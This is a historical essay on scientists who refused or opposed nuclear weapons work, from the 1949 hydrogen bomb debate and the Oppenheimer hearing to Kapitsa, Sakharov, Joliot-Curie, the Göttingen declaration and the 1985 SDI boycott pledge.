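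The scientists got much less of what they wanted on secrecy. News of a spy case in February 1946 led Congress to toughen the bill, and the final Act allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States. It also required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who would see restricted information. International control failed at the United Nations in December 1946. The Act also kept fissionable material and the plants that made it in government ownership, under the Commission. The scientists had won civilian control of a state monopoly, so an American who wanted to design nuclear weapons still needed the government's permission.

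### The advice of October 1949

The Act also gave scientists an official way to advise the Commission on scientific and technical matters, through a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians appointed by the president. Committee members had access to the secret programme, but they had no vote on the Commission and no control over its budget. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and its members included Conant, Fermi, the physicist Isidor Rabi and Glenn Seaborg.

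In the autumn of 1949 the Commission asked the committee about the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make forms of hydrogen fuse, and its power has no fixed limit because designers can keep adding cheap fuel. Physicists had discussed the idea since 1942 but done little work on it since the war. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, called for an effort comparable to the wartime project. Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez made the same case to McMahon.

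*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes the Commission's questions to the committee. The Commission asked about cost and feasibility, but also whether the United States would clearly use a Super if it had one, and what its military value would be. The Commission had therefore invited the kind of broad judgement that officials later held against Oppenheimer.

Eight members met at the end of October, and several changed their minds within days. Oppenheimer had written on 21 October that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". On the Saturday, Fermi and Rabi leaned towards going ahead, but on the Sunday they signed a condemnation of the weapon. Conant opposed it throughout, and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, thought the committee might have favoured the Super without Conant. Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report in 1945, was in Europe and wrote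 that he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) supported other work on nuclear weapons. It asked for studies of how to make more bomb material, more work on battlefield atomic weapons and a new reactor. But its members agreed that an all-out effort on the Super would be wrong "at the present moment", even though they thought it had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Their technical objections were that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that a Super might cost more than atomic bombs for the same area of damage. They also wrote that using the Super would take "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. They asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement.

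The members disagreed about how binding the American restraint should be. Six, including Conant and Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex that said "a super bomb should never be produced". They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could answer a Soviet super bomb with its existing atomic bombs. They also argued that the United States could set an example of limits on war by forgoing the weapon.

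Fermi and Rabi used harsher language in their minority annex, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they asked for a more conditional commitment. They wanted the president to declare the programme wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge against it. If the Soviets refused, the United States could reconsider. The pledge might work even without inspectors, because no country could be confident in such a weapon without testing it, and they thought existing instruments would probably detect a test.

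Galison and Bernstein find that neither annex explained why members who had accepted slow work on the Super since 1947 turned against it just after the Soviet test, or why the weapon would become necessary if the Soviets had it. The members had one rushed weekend to settle these questions.

### How Truman decided

The committee persuaded most of the Commission, which split 3–2 against the Super on 9 November. The Commission ordinarily took responsibility for developing new weapons, but it told Truman in a report (printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*) that it could not make the final decision on the Super, which then passed to people the committee did not advise.

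Supporters of the hydrogen bomb lobbied Truman and his advisers harder than its opponents did. Rabi later regretted that committee members had gone home straight after their meeting. McMahon wrote to Truman that he saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did equal damage, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be "intolerable" for only the Soviets to have the weapon. Oppenheimer put his case to his friend Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State. According to an associate, Acheson asked afterwards, "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" Oppenheimer then gave up his plan to appeal to Truman.

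The committee's opponents also had more freedom to speak. When the story reached the newspapers in November, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing it in public, and the advisers seem to have obeyed. Arthur Compton and the chemist Harold Urey, who held no advisory posts, publicly supported the bomb in January, as did several senators. Committee members had access to secrets and to the Commission, but they could not run the kind of public campaign that had defeated the May–Johnson bill.

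On 31 January 1950 Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and a reluctant Lilienthal recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, at least as far as a test. Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. Galison and Bernstein call the decision "virtually inevitable", given Truman's leanings, pressure from Congress and the public, and his respect for Acheson.

Several opponents blamed secrecy for the result, but polls only partly support this view. In a survey taken around the announcement, 73% backed building the bomb and 18% did not, but by March, 68% wanted to seek international control before proceeding. An open debate might have increased the pressure to try the Fermi–Rabi proposal, but there is little sign that the public would have accepted the majority's unconditional promise.

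Some committee members asked Lilienthal that afternoon whether they should resign. He urged them not to, and they stayed, under a new order from Truman that kept the programme secret.

### Bethe's refusal and return

Bethe's help was more valuable than most physicists' because he was one of the few who had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bombs. In October 1949, Teller asked him to return to Los Alamos full-time. Teller believed that Oppenheimer then talked Bethe out of it, but in the Nuclear Museum's *Hans Bethe’s Interview (1982)*, Bethe said he had decided independently. He recalled a long conversation with the physicist Victor Weisskopf in which they agreed that even winning a war with hydrogen bombs would not leave a world they wanted to preserve.

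In February 1950 Hans Bethe told Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that developing the hydrogen bomb was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". He said he would stay out of all discussion of it, but might reconsider if war broke out. He refused this work without leaving his role at the laboratory, where he lists himself as a consultant from 1946 onwards in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*. He also kept his professorship at Cornell.

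He could also speak publicly, within limits. He and eleven other prominent physicists asked the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first, and he made the same request on television. But when he wrote an article for *Scientific American*, the Commission objected to parts of it and had the magazine destroy about 3,000 printed copies. The magazine published a version with cuts.

The Korean War began in June 1950, and Bethe started work on the hydrogen bomb that summer. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said he had mainly hoped to prove that such a weapon was impossible. A convincing proof would have applied to the Soviets as well and made both sides safer. For some months, such a proof looked achievable. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that Teller's wartime design needed far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than Teller's group had calculated,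 and further work by Ulam and Fermi made the design look even less promising.

In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found another approach, using radiation from a fission bomb to compress the hydrogen fuel to very high density. Bethe thought it was almost sure to succeed and that the Soviets could presumably do it too, so he now wanted the United States to have the weapon first. He presented the idea to the advisory committee and others that June, because Teller thought Oppenheimer and Rabi would take it better from Bethe. Oppenheimer called the design "technically sweet" and later said the committee would never have opposed the bomb in 1949 if this had been the proposal. If so, some of the members' opposition had depended on the poor design they were shown, despite the absolute wording of the majority annex.

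### Whether the abstentions delayed the bomb

Recruitment suffered. In March 1950 Bradbury complained of the "absence of enthusiasm" among Oppenheimer, Bethe, Weisskopf and the people they influenced. The theorist Julian Schwinger would not come as things stood, and Feynman turned down a direct appeal from his former teacher John Wheeler. In an account reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department*, the physicist Kenneth Ford, who joined as a young man, could name only three senior full-time recruits: Wheeler, Teller and Lothar Nordheim. Wheeler eventually moved part of the work to Princeton because, as he told Lawrence, the men would not come to it.

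It is much less clear that more people would have produced a bomb sooner. Bethe testified that nobody had a workable design until early 1951, so extra staff would have had nothing useful to do. In his later history, he wrote that the weapon also needed better fission bombs, which arrived around 1950 or 1951, and fast computers, which were not adequate until 1952. The theoretical division at Los Alamos still grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950. The laboratory exploded a full-scale device on 1 November 1952, less than two years after the workable design emerged.

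Teller disagreed. He regarded the 1951 idea as a natural development of earlier work that more effort would have produced sooner, and he testified that with Oppenheimer's moral support in 1945, the United States would have had the hydrogen bomb about four years earlier. Both men had a position to defend, since Bethe (1952), in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, was already answering complaints that the laboratory had moved too slowly, and Teller was justifying his own complaints about it. Galison and Bernstein note the irony that Teller's critics stressed his genius, to show that nobody could have hurried the discovery, while Teller stressed how natural it was.

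Bethe has the stronger argument about the period after Truman's decision. Ulam found his part of the Teller–Ulam design while studying fission weapons, so a larger team working on the old Super might have missed it. Schwinger or Feynman might still have found it in 1950. But the abstentions did not stop the programme, and there is no good evidence that they changed the date of the test.

By 1952 even the president found it hard to change the schedule for the first hydrogen bomb test. A State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Bush proposed postponing the test and seeking an agreement with Moscow to ban such tests, but the proposal found no support in Washington. Truman wanted a short delay to keep the test out of the presidential election, and gave up after the Commission's advisers said a delay would be too wasteful.

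### The case against Oppenheimer

Opponents of the hydrogen bomb had begun to lose their positions before the Oppenheimer hearing. Wendell Latimer, a Berkeley chemist who favoured the bomb, told the FBI that he had helped to defeat Conant for the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences in 1950. In 1952 Latimer, Urey and others urged Truman not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the advisory committee. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and the physicist Lee DuBridge run out that summer.

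Oppenheimer kept a consultant's contract and his clearance. Strauss became chairman of the Commission in July 1953. In November, William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent him the charges on 23 December. Nichols had handled the Szilard petition as Groves's deputy.

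Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives before and during the war. The most damaging involved Haakon Chevalier, a friend who in 1943 had raised the possibility of passing information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer had refused, but he reported the approach late and lied to security officers about it. Nichols also charged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb before and after Truman's decision, persuaded other scientists not to work on it, and slowed its development.

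The hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954 before a three-member board. The board's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned Oppenheimer about the majority annex and asked whether it had opposed only a crash programme. Oppenheimer replied, "No. It opposed the program", as printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. Bradbury testified that he had done nothing to slow the bomb. Teller said he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he "understood better, and therefore trust more".

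All eight witnesses against Oppenheimer had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949. But five other early supporters, including Bradbury and the mathematician John von Neumann, testified for him, so people could favour the weapon without treating his advice as a security risk.

The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. According to Time's *A Matter of Character*, the majority worried that he had exceeded the role of a scientific adviser by using "highly persuasive influence" on matters that were not purely technical. The dissenter, the chemist Ward Evans, wrote that Oppenheimer "did not hinder the development of the H-bomb".

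On 29 June, one day before Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire, the Commission upheld the result by 4–1. One commissioner explained that letting the contract lapse would not settle whether other scientists could go on consulting him about secret work. Three of the four in the majority relied on his "character" and "associations", the terms of the 1946 Act, and said they had given no weight to his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. The fourth, Murray (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, reached the same result for different reasons and thought the others had misread the evidence. Henry Smyth, the only scientist on the Commission, dissented. He had opposed the Super in 1949.

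Officially, Oppenheimer did not lose his clearance for giving unwelcome advice. But the Commission already knew most of the older material when it let him keep his clearance in 1947. Although the rules had since become stricter and officials in Washington more anxious about Communists, the hydrogen bomb dispute best explains why Borden and Strauss pursued him in particular. His lies about the Chevalier incident gave them a case they could not have built from the 1949 report alone.

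The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) said Oppenheimer had received a just hearing, with four lawyers and the chance to cross-examine witnesses. However, the FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss, and the lawyers could not see secret documents that Robb could use. In December 2022, long after Oppenheimer's death in 1967, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the flawed process had broken the Commission's own rules. Losing his clearance had ended Oppenheimer's government work, but he kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a private institution.

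### The effect on other advisers

Aftergood (2006), in *FAS Statement on Personnel Security (1954)*, writes that the case sent "shock waves" through the scientific community, because few scientists had done more for the government than Oppenheimer. The board's reasoning gave advisers a particular reason for caution, since it suggested that a scientist who argued about policy as well as physics could later have to defend that advice on security grounds, even if officials had asked for it.

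In February 1950, after the arrest of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, Strauss told the FBI's director that the case would make many physicists "very careful of what they say publicly", which he saw as useful. Oppenheimer was careful well before his 1954 hearing. Bethe testified that after Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, Oppenheimer would never discuss policy with him because he followed the president's order so strictly.

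But the hearing did not silence the best-known dissenters. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest. Rabi, who had condemned the Super and testified for Oppenheimer, continued to chair the General Advisory Committee until 1956. Von Neumann joined the Commission itself in 1955. Bethe kept his security clearance, and in 1958 he led a government panel on whether the United States could detect Soviet tests under a ban, the question behind the Fermi–Rabi proposal. President Dwight Eisenhower suspended American testing that autumn. Many physicists shunned Teller. In 1952 he had asked the FBI to withhold some of his remarks about Oppenheimer because he expected his position to become untenable if other scientists learned of them.

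Rabi and Bethe were eminent, had secure jobs outside government and had nothing like the Chevalier affair in their security files. A younger physicist with left-wing friends had more reason to keep quiet, and an adviser who decided not to write a memo would have left historians no record of that decision. The hearing may well have silenced such people, but it did not stop opponents of the hydrogen bomb from advising the government.

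## Objectors in the Soviet, French and West German nuclear programmes, 1945–1986

Pyotr Kapitsa, a Soviet physicist, quarrelled with the head of his country's bomb project in 1945. Oppenheimer still had a job at a private institute after losing his clearance in 1954, but Kapitsa had nowhere comparable to go, because the Soviet government ran the project, owned the other physics laboratories and decided who could leave the country. He had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years when the authorities stopped him from returning there after a visit to the Soviet Union in 1934. They built him an institute in Moscow and bought his Cambridge equipment for it.

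### Kapitsa against Beria

Kapitsa objected by writing privately to Soviet leaders. He wrote 45 letters to Stalin alone, according to an interview with his assistant, *Pavel Rubinin (Peter Kapitza's assistant)* (Kalinina, 1992). In some of his letters, he defended arrested colleagues, and the theorists Vladimir Fok and Lev Landau were released from prison after he intervened. He usually argued that treating scientists better would serve the state.

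On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet government set up a Special Committee to build an atomic bomb, chaired by Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police. Its only two physicists were Pyotr Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head. On 3 October Kapitsa wrote to Stalin asking to leave the committee. He complained about Beria's rudeness and said the state would one day have to give scientists the standing that patriarchs once had beside emperors, but Stalin did not reply.

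Kapitsa's second letter, on 25 November, was mostly about how to run the project. He thought the Soviet Union should find a cheaper and quicker route to the bomb than the American one and concentrate on a single approach. He wanted administrators' orders to require a scientist's signature. He compared Beria to a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score, and asked Stalin to show Beria the letter because it was "not a denunciation, but useful criticism". Stalin released Kapitsa from the committee on 21 December, according to V. V. Cheparukhin's biographical essay *Pyotr Leonidovich Kapitsa*.

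Beria then asked for permission to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin reportedly answered, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." The story comes from a general who told Kapitsa he had been in the room. The general said Stalin thought Kapitsa was too famous in the West to arrest. The historian David Holloway, in The New York Review of Books, suggests Stalin may also have wanted to show Beria who was in charge. Nobody can verify Stalin's remark, but it is consistent with what happened next.

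Kapitsa also ran the agency that made industrial oxygen by a method he had invented. In April 1946 a state commission approved his latest equipment, with a few minor criticisms. The government then told the commission to re-examine the agency's whole record and added new members, including three engineers whom Kapitsa considered his opponents. The enlarged commission condemned his method. On 17 August 1946 the government dismissed him from both the oxygen agency and his institute, officially because of the oxygen work.

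Kapitsa moved to his country house, where he built a small laboratory, and still did some teaching at Moscow University. He lost that teaching job in January 1950, after he stayed away from the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. Cheparukhin writes that even after Stalin's death and Beria's arrest in 1953, officials in the atomic programme resisted returning his institute to him because it was now doing nuclear weapons research. He became its director again on 28 January 1955.

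His objection changed nothing he had complained about. Beria stayed in charge, Kurchatov continued to pursue several methods at once, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed the American design.

### The story that he refused on moral grounds

Many later accounts described Kapitsa as a conscientious objector. After Stalin's death, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Dr. Kapitsa, Famed Jewish Scientist, Reported Now Free in Russia* relayed a report that he had refused to work on nuclear weapons and had insisted that a scientist must judge the direction of his own research. When Kapitsa won a Nobel Prize in 1978, Whitney's *Soviet Nobel-winner has never toed the line* repeated that his refusal had angered Stalin. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country after Stalin, recalled a less noble reason. According to *Troubles with Intellectuals*, an extract from Khrushchev's memoirs,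 Kapitsa told him that military work was secret and that he wanted to be famous.

Holloway traces the story to Beria, who spread a rumour that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and did not want to work on the bomb. People in the West who heard it took his reported reluctance as a sign of principle. But in his letters of 1945, Kapitsa objected to Beria's management and to copying the Americans, not to building a Soviet bomb. Kuchment, in *Letters from Soviet Physicist Peter Kapitsa*, also rejects the idea that Kapitsa left the project as a pacifist, and notes that in 1950, while still in disgrace, Kapitsa sent the leadership a plan for missile defence.

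Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, suggests that Kapitsa may not have wanted to resign. Kapitsa complained that he felt responsible for the project but had no power to run it his way. He also urged Stalin to choose leaders by what they had already achieved, and Kurchatov was often criticised on that ground. Kozhevnikov thinks Kapitsa was asking for more control and lost a political fight to people who were better at politics. This is plausible, though Kapitsa did ask twice to be released, the second time "very insistently".

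Kapitsa's proposals were meant to redirect the work so that it produced the bomb sooner. There is no good evidence from 1945 that he had moral doubts, though he could have had some and left them out because it was dangerous to express them in a letter to Stalin.

Kapitsa's quarrel may also have made life harder for other physicists. In January 1946, a month after Kapitsa left the committee, Kurchatov met with Stalin. Kurchatov's notes from the meeting record misgivings about whether Kapitsa and three other senior physicists were working for the good of the country.

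### Sakharov and the nuclear tests

Khrushchev compared Kapitsa unfavourably with Andrei Sakharov, who had also objected but, as Khrushchev put it, had still given the country the hydrogen bomb. Sakharov had twice turned down invitations to leave pure physics for secret work. In 1948, the government put his research group on the hydrogen bomb without asking for his consent. That summer he came up with the design for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, which the military exploded on 12 August 1953.

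Sakharov's usefulness protected him early on. According to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb*, an online history that draws on his memoirs, he refused to join the Communist Party in 1948 and told a security general that he condemned its mass arrests. Most people would have been punished severely for saying this, but the authorities left him alone. In December 1952 he and ten other physicists wrote to Beria because they feared that a newspaper attack on Einstein's theories would start a political purge of physics. They argued that atomic technology depended on relativity and quantum theory, which Beria could hardly dismiss because he needed the bombs. The purge did not happen, though Stalin's death three months later may also have helped.

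Opposing nuclear tests was much harder. Sakharov calculated that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill up to 10,000 people worldwide, through tiny doses of radiation over thousands of years. In 1958 Khrushchev personally approved a popular-science article by Sakharov on the subject. The Soviet Union had just announced a halt to its tests, and the article made the Americans look irresponsible for continuing. It appeared in a magazine for foreign readers, so the Soviet public did not see it.

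Khrushchev changed his mind within months and ordered new tests. Sakharov drew up a plan to avoid them, which he describes in a page of his memoirs reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023). He proposed waiting at least a year, redesigning the devices so that the military could deploy them without testing, and replacing explosions with computers and laboratory experiments, methods that American and Russian weapons laboratories came to rely on decades later. Kurchatov broadly agreed and flew to the Crimea to persuade Khrushchev, who rejected the plan. Sakharov heard that Khrushchev never trusted Kurchatov again. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September 1958, but by November it had paused again, as had the United States and Britain.

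On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told a Kremlin meeting of nuclear scientists that the Soviet Union would end its pause in nuclear testing. During the meeting Sakharov passed him a note saying that new tests would let the Americans improve their own weapons, and asking whether testing would do lasting damage to the test-ban talks and to disarmament. Over dinner Khrushchev lectured him for half an hour in front of his colleagues, telling him, "Leave politics to us – we're the specialists." Sakharov was the only one there who objected openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, and he then obeyed the order.

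Sakharov went on to lead the design of the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet military tested over the Arctic on 30 October 1961. He halved its planned power to reduce the harm from radiation. As chief designer he had the authority to make that change, but not to decide whether to test the bomb. Apart from a public scolding, he was not punished for his objection. The following March, Khrushchev embraced him and gave him his third medal as a Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest civilian honour.

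### The duplicate test and the test ban

In 1962 two Soviet laboratories, Sakharov's and a newer rival, had almost identical warheads ready to test. Sakharov thought the second explosion would kill people for no purpose. He asked the minister in charge, Yefim Slavsky, to cancel it, and offered the rival laboratory's director a deal under which his own laboratory would give up its test. The rival's device exploded on 25 September and worked as predicted, but it was somewhat heavier than the device from Sakharov's laboratory, which the ministry still wanted to test.

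Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev, which very few scientists could have done with their head of government. Khrushchev did not stop the test, and Slavsky secretly moved it forward by several hours, on 27 September, so that Sakharov could not interfere. Sakharov put his head on his desk and wept, and later called this the most terrible lesson of his life. He had been willing to sacrifice his own laboratory's success and had reached Khrushchev in time for him to stop the test, but Khrushchev and Slavsky disagreed with him and did not have to give him a reason.

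Sakharov was more successful in 1963. Talks on a complete test ban had stalled over how to check for underground explosions. That spring Viktor Adamsky, who worked under Sakharov, suggested banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. This would also end most of the fallout. Sakharov was no longer alone in his concern. Adamsky later wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that he and his colleagues had worried about the medical dangers of testing. Adamsky wrote a memorandum to Khrushchev, and Sakharov used his connections to get the idea to the leadership quickly. Khrushchev proposed such a ban on 2 July, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August.

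Sakharov was proud of his part, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation credits his concern with contributing to the Soviet decision. But President Eisenhower had already proposed starting with a ban on atmospheric tests several years earlier, and Khrushchev had turned it down. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then brought both countries close to nuclear war and made an agreement more attractive to them. The memorandum may have given Khrushchev a convenient proposal when he was already looking for one, but he is not known to have cited it as his reason.

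This request was also much easier to grant than the earlier ones. The treaty allowed underground tests, so the laboratories could go on developing weapons. Sakharov still got most of what he had asked for since 1958, because he had objected mainly to the fallout and not to Soviet nuclear weapons.

### When Sakharov's work stopped protecting him

By the mid-1960s the weapons programme depended much less on Sakharov. The main designs existed, others could refine them, and he was spending more time on cosmology. He was also taking up subjects beyond those officials had been willing to hear him on. In 1966 he joined a silent demonstration for human rights in Moscow. After he wrote to the government in support of dissidents, it cut his pay and removed him from an administrative post. In 1967 the authorities refused him permission to publish an article on missile defence in a Soviet newspaper.

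In 1968, without waiting for permission, he wrote a long essay, *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence and Intellectual Freedom*, which warned about nuclear war and argued that countries could not be secure without freedom of thought. He did not hide it, and the secretary who typed it at his secret laboratory gave a copy to the KGB. He let it circulate in typescript, and it reached *The New York Times* in July. That month the authorities banned him from the laboratory, where he had worked for eighteen years, and in 1969 they formally dismissed him from the weapons programme.

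Sakharov became less useful to the government at about the same time as he went public, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. If he had published the essay in 1953, the government would have had a strong reason to keep him at work, though probably under much closer guard. The pay cut suggests that he was already losing protection before the essay appeared abroad. But officials tolerated his private complaints about tests from 1958 until the treaty of 1963, whereas they removed him from secret work within weeks of the essay's publication abroad.

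Kapitsa, by contrast, kept writing privately and mostly about science. Rubinin said Kapitsa believed in talking to the authorities one to one and thought only people in power could change the country. Kozhevnikov argues that this restraint helped Kapitsa last. It also limited what he could ask for, since he had to give reasons the leadership might accept.

Sakharov's weapons work had once made it safer for him to speak, but when he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, the government would not let him travel to Oslo because he knew military secrets. In January 1980, after he criticised the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the government took away his honours and sent him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. Kapitsa wrote to Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, that putting more pressure on Sakharov and the physicist Yuri Orlov had achieved nothing, and suggested backing down. Sakharov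 remained in Gorky until December 1986, when the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, telephoned to say he could return to Moscow.

Orlov, who was much less famous, was in prison when Sakharov was exiled to Gorky, so reputation probably still gave Sakharov some protection. The government had also changed since the 1930s, when, Holloway writes, anyone who tried to be a dissident like Sakharov would have disappeared at once.

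### Joliot-Curie and the French bomb

Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and a Communist, was the first High Commissioner of France's atomic energy commission, where he oversaw the building of the country's first reactor. In April 1950 he told the Communist Party's congress that progressive scientists would not give "a jot of their science to make war against the Soviet Union", and he lost his post for this public refusal. He had expected to be dismissed and, according to the American Institute of Physics, told friends that he could not imagine what further reason ministers would want.

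Prime Minister Georges Bidault dismissed Joliot-Curie on 28 April. Time reported that Bidault openly gave the reason, saying that Joliot-Curie's public statements and unreserved acceptance of the party's resolutions made it impossible to keep him. A few months later his wife, the physicist Irène Joliot-Curie, lost her post as a commissioner.

Joliot-Curie kept his professorship at the Collège de France, as Atomic Archive's biography *Frédéric Joliot-Curie* notes, and he could still speak and campaign. In 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a warning about nuclear war from eleven prominent intellectuals. When he died in 1958, France gave him a state funeral. Francis Perrin, by then High Commissioner himself, called him the most brilliant French physicist of his generation in an address printed as *Funérailles nationales de Frédéric Joliot* (Perrin, 1958). The French government had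 removed Joliot-Curie from one job, while the Soviet government had taken Kapitsa's laboratory as well and invented a technical failure to justify it.

France had not yet decided to build a bomb when Bidault dismissed Joliot-Curie. Parliament approved a plan to produce plutonium in 1952, Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a test in April 1958, and the bomb exploded in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960. Joliot-Curie might have slowed this down if he had stayed, because the commission he had run made the plutonium. But ministers could have replaced him at any point, and they did so before they needed his help to build a bomb. He had also refused only to contribute to a war against the Soviet Union, not to build nuclear weapons at all, so Bidault could present the dismissal as a response to his loyalty to the Communist Party and avoid arguing about whether France should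 have a bomb.

### The Göttingen Eighteen

In West Germany, eighteen physicists refused to work on nuclear weapons when their government had no programme to build them. The government wanted to equip its new army with tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for battlefield use. Several of the physicists had privately tried to talk the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, out of it. According to the University of Göttingen, they considered those talks a failure after 5 April 1957, when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer played down the danger of such weapons to the press. *50 Years of Anti-Nuke* (Kuoppamäki, 2007) quotes him as calling them "nothing more than the development of the artillery".

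The physicists published their reply on 12 April. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker wrote most of it, and the signers included Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg. Their first point, in a translation from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, was that a tactical bomb had the same destructive effects as an ordinary atomic bomb. They accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace, but did not think it would do so for ever. They argued that a small country like West Germany would be safer if it voluntarily gave up nuclear weapons of every kind.

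In the *Göttingen Declaration* (1957), Bopp, Born and colleagues promised that none of them would take part "in any way" in making, testing or using atomic weapons, but said they would continue working on peaceful atomic energy. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) noted approvingly that they had protested only against their own government's plans, not against nuclear warfare in general.

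The physicists risked little by refusing at this stage. They were professors and research directors, none of them had a weapons job to lose, and they knew no German bomb secrets that the government could accuse them of revealing. Adenauer first responded that they lacked the knowledge to judge the matter, which was close to what Khrushchev told Sakharov four years later. But he faced an election that September and had to answer them in public. On 17 April he met several of them, and afterwards the two sides announced that West Germany would still not make its own nuclear weapons, so the government had no reason to ask nuclear scientists for help.

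In October 1954, as part of the agreements that brought West Germany into NATO, Adenauer had promised not to manufacture nuclear weapons on West German territory. The physicists were therefore refusing to do work that the government had already agreed not to undertake. The plan they most wanted to stop did not depend on their work, because the United States would make the warheads and keep custody of them, while West Germany supplied aircraft and missiles that could carry them.

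That plan went ahead after Adenauer's party won an absolute majority in the election, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with nuclear weapons under NATO. Kuoppamäki notes that the signers could not stop nuclear weapons from being stationed in Germany. Their declaration helped start a large public campaign against the weapons, but the campaign did not reverse the vote.

Strauss had not given up on production either. In April 1958 he and the French and Italian defence ministers agreed to cooperate on nuclear weapons, which might have allowed West Germany to take part without making anything on its own soil. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power that June, ended the arrangement because he wanted a purely French bomb. This episode is strong evidence that the Göttingen physicists had not settled the question a year earlier.

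West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975, extending its earlier promise to cover acquiring nuclear weapons from anyone. It went without a bomb more because of its allies' demands and its dependence on American protection than because of the Göttingen declaration. No West German government tried to build a bomb at home. If one had, the declaration's eighteen signatories would have mattered much more, because they included many of the country's leading nuclear physicists and had publicly committed to refusing to take part.

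## Refusing to work on American missile defence, 1983–1990

The Göttingen physicists promised not to do weapons work, though nobody was offering them any. In 1985 American scientists made a similar promise about a programme that was already recruiting. President Ronald Reagan had called in March 1983 for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon responded with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars, to research ways of shooting down Soviet missiles in flight with lasers, particle beams and interceptors, some of them in space. The Pentagon planned to spend $26 billion on it over five years.

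SDI needed scientists because most of the weapons it planned did not exist. It began in 1984 by taking over about $1 billion worth of projects at national laboratories and military contractors, which already had staff. It also wanted university researchers, for their reputations as well as their ideas. James Ionson, the astrophysicist who ran its basic research office, told a meeting of academics in March 1985 that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and influence Congress to be more generous, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. Paul Gray, the president of MIT, objected that SDI was trying to use universities as "political instruments". Ionson's remark also showed scientists that by refusing to take part they could withhold their endorsement as well as their labour.

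### The pledge

Two junior physicists at Cornell, the postdoctoral researcher David Wright and the graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund, started a campaign in May 1985 to boycott the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the two groups joined forces. In their pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, the signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and argued that anyone who took part would lend their institution's name to a programme "of dubious scientific validity" just when it was seeking support in Congress. They therefore promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and said they hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting the programme.

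By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge. The Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that the signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. Ionson replied that the pledge would have no impact "whatsoever" because most signers worked in fields SDI did not need. A spokesman added that the programme had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for university research in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only 10% of them. Gronlund conceded that there were "lots of people still willing to work on it".

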